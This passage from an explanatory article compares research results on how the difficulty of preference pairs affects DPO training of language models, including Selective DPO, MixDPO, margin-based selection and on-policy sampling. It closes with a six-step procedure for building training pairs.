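Dropping hard pairs did, however, lower scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where all four models did worse after Selective DPO than after DPO. The largest drop was in Mistral, which scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues explain that mathematics questions are often among the hard pairs, and that Mistral also gave correct answers in a format the test didn't accept.

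### Wrong labels or too little capacity?

Gao and colleagues believe that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. As evidence, they trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, adding pairs from easiest to hardest, and estimated the best share of the data to use. It was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. The estimates come from parabolas fitted to ten runs per size, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it is plausible that the best share rises with model size.

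They also tested whether wrong labels caused the drop in quality by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Quality still dropped, so most of those labels probably weren't wrong, but many could have been. For example, if 30% were wrong before the reversal, 70% would be wrong after it, and if half were wrong, half would still be wrong.

Their own examples suggest that noise is partly why some pairs are hard. In one of the three hardest pairs, the prompt asks only for punctuation. The rejected response supplies it, while the chosen one adds a long description of the Alaskan coast. In another, the chosen response has the same kind of gushing voice that training on the easiest pairs teaches the model to avoid. Either label might be just as hard for a larger model to predict.

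A different experiment separates some of these possibilities. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on subsets of 2,000 pairs, which they picked by several kinds of margin. GPT-4 judged the results:

| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward model margin: largest | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
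| Reward model margin: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model margin: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Small DPO model's margin: largest | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Small DPO model's margin: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Small DPO model's margin: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Similar responses | 41.3% | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

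Training on the pairs with the most negative margins did by far the most damage. The reward model or the small DPO model disagrees strongly with the labels on these pairs, so many of the labels are probably wrong. Models trained on pairs with margins near zero, which are closest to ties, scored somewhat below models trained on random pairs.

The similar-response subset did about as well as random pairs. However, the subset contains pairs in which the prompt helps the model predict both responses by about the same amount, which is only a rough measure of how similar their wording is.

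During training, the loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, which suggests that the model didn't lack the capacity to learn them. It seems to have learned the opposite preference. When such pairs are mixed with ordinary ones, the two groups train the model toward conflicting preferences, and each group appears hard when evaluated with a model trained on the other.

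### Near-ties as examples to imitate

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treated a pair as difficult when its two responses were close in quality. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The win rate fell as the pairs became more difficult.

MixDPO keeps near-ties but trains on them differently. It first runs DPO on the clearer pairs, from the largest rating gap to the smallest. It then applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset. This makes sense because comparing two equally good answers provides little information about preference, but both may be worth imitating. SFT also avoids the risk of lowering the probability of a good rejected response.

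These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO improved AlpacaEval and MT-Bench results but scored almost four points lower than DPO on Arena-Hard. In this comparison, Selective DPO's advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval disappeared when scores were corrected for length, so it may have come mostly from longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour long responses.

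The gain from SFT also depends heavily on which pairs are used for it. When Pang and colleagues extended SFT to every pair with a gap below 1, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%. When they raised the limit to 1.5, which covered about half the dataset, it fell to 3.8%, and the raw win rate fell to 2.6%, well below the starting model's. When they used the second-hardest tenth of the pairs for SFT and the hardest tenth for DPO, the length-controlled win rate was 8.7%, no better than plain DPO. A brief SFT stage on near-ties may be useful, but these results don't establish that near-ties in general are good SFT data.

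Pang and colleagues also found that sorting pairs from easy to hard beat random order. Part of the benefit may come from the learning rate, which falls to nearly zero by the end of training under their default cosine schedule. Ignoring warm-up, it averages about 0.8% of its peak over the last tenth of the steps, compared with 50% over the whole run. At such a low rate, putting the hardest pairs last is close to leaving them out of training.

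### Pairs from the model's own samples

On-policy pairs tend to become harder as training goes on. When a model gives good answers consistently, two random samples are often nearly equal in quality. Developers usually compensate by sampling several responses and pairing the best with the worst. If quality follows a bell curve, the average gap between the best and worst of five samples is 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for two random samples.

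That gap includes the judge's errors. If the errors vary as much as the true quality does, only about half of the measured gap is real on average. Deng and colleagues saw this problem in practice when many of the pairs chosen for their wide gap under one reward model had ambiguous preferences under a second model of about the same strength.

Even so, on-policy pairs did well in their experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 6,000 random pairs from two versions of UltraFeedback. Training on other models' responses gave a length-controlled win rate of 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2, no better than the starting model's 22.9%. Training on the model's own samples gave 31.5%. The source of the responses may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4 rated the other models' responses and a small ranking model rated the model's own samples.

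They also repeated the process for three rounds. In each round, the current model answered 20,000 prompts, a reward model picked the pairs, and they trained the current model on those pairs with DPO. A second version of each run kept only the 5,000 pairs per round on which several margin measures agreed.

| Starting model | Pairs per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 20,000 | 17.6% | 23.1% | 29.0% |
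| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 5,000 | 16.4% | 23.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20,000 | 40.5% | 42.5% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5,000 | 42.2% | 46.4% | 48.5% |

These length-controlled win rates rose in every round. Three-quarters of the new pairs were apparently unnecessary or slightly harmful. Answers also grew longer in all four runs. In the top row, their average length rose by 83% between the first round and the third, so new pairs alone don't keep answers from growing much longer.

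### Why the findings differ

Much of the conflict disappears when we separate the kinds of difficulty. Pairs on which a trained model or a reward model strongly disagrees with the label are usually harmful. Near-ties are weak training data for DPO, and pairs with similar responses have no consistent effect in the few tests available. None of these experiments isolates the pairs that the argument for hard negatives describes, in which the rejected answer is plausible but wrong and someone has verified the label.

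Qi and colleagues' results remain the main exception. Like Deng and colleagues, they used UltraFeedback and a margin from a DPO-trained model, but they found that pairs with the lowest margins were the most useful. The difference may come from the model used to select the pairs. If Qi and colleagues' model had enough preference training to give most pairs positive margins, the lowest tenth might consist mainly of pairs with margins near zero. Deng and colleagues' model was trained on only 2,000 pairs, and the harmful subset had strongly negative margins.

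The best difficulty also depends on the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated each pair's influence by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on 3,000 validation pairs. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the pair should also lower the validation loss. They divided 5,000 training pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO on each third, using two models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

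Training on pairs with low influence raised the loss on separate test pairs. Training on pairs with high influence lowered it at first, but it later rose even though the average margin kept growing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a few pairs gaining very wide margins while the margins of many others shrank. Only the middle third of pairs, ranked by influence, gave steady improvement.

Some pairs helped one model and harmed the other. This is consistent with the stable learning order that Gao and colleagues observed, because the order of difficulty can be the same for two models even if one can learn from more of the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, and the ranking helped, though slightly less than the larger model's own.

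Label quality matters too. Hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than in the cleaner Argilla-7k.

Whether harder pairs help should also depend on the loss. IPO's squared loss gives badly misranked pairs the most weight, so wrong labels should hurt it the most. Deng and colleagues found that training on their selection of clear pairs beat training on the full dataset with IPO, KTO and SLiC, and raised win rates by more than 12% with IPO. The IPO gain fits the prediction, but it is a single result. The SLiC result also shows that easy pairs can be the better choice under a hinge loss, at least when the alternative includes unreliable labels.

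### A procedure for building pairs

Some of these steps have experimental support, while others rest mainly on reasoning.

1. Sample about five responses per prompt from the current model, and pair a good one with a worse one. Experiments support using the model's own samples, although the labels often differed between the runs compared. If all five responses are bad, a response from a person or a stronger model may be a better choice for the chosen side. That last suggestion is reasoning.

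2. Check the labels with at least two judges. Experiments support this step. Deng and colleagues turn each margin into a probability that the label is right and multiply the probabilities. With two judges at 0.8 and 0.7, the combined probability is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90. At 0.8 and 0.2 it is 0.5, so the pair ranks low. The formula assumes that the judges make independent errors, which is optimistic if they learned from similar data. Where possible, check the answer itself, for example by running code or comparing a final number.

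3. Drop near-duplicates with a trivial difference. UltraFeedback contains a pair in which one sentence has "into" and the other has "to", and both have a rating of 8. Keep a pair with similar wording if the difference decides which answer is correct, but watch the chosen response's log-probability. This step rests mostly on the gradient argument. Filtering by CHES score helped in the refusal experiment, but the similar-response subset did no clear harm.

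4. Mix difficulties. Experiments support a majority of clear pairs and the removal of those that a trained model finds hardest. Dropping the hardest fifth to third is a reasonable first try, given the estimates for Qwen2.5. Check that the filter hasn't removed most of the mathematics or of a particular language. Then add plausible wrong answers with verified labels, matched to the correct ones in length and format. The case for adding them is still reasoning.

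5. Refresh the pairs when most have met the hinge target, or after each pass through the data. Three rounds of new samples improved win rates in experiments, but the best time to refresh is a guess. Judge the new pairs afresh, because a pair that was hard for the old model may be easy for the new one.

6. Inspect the model's own answers after every round, as when choosing a checkpoint. The collapses and length increases in earlier experiments support this step. If answers are getting longer, compare the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses before the next round, and rebalance the pairs if the chosen ones are usually longer.
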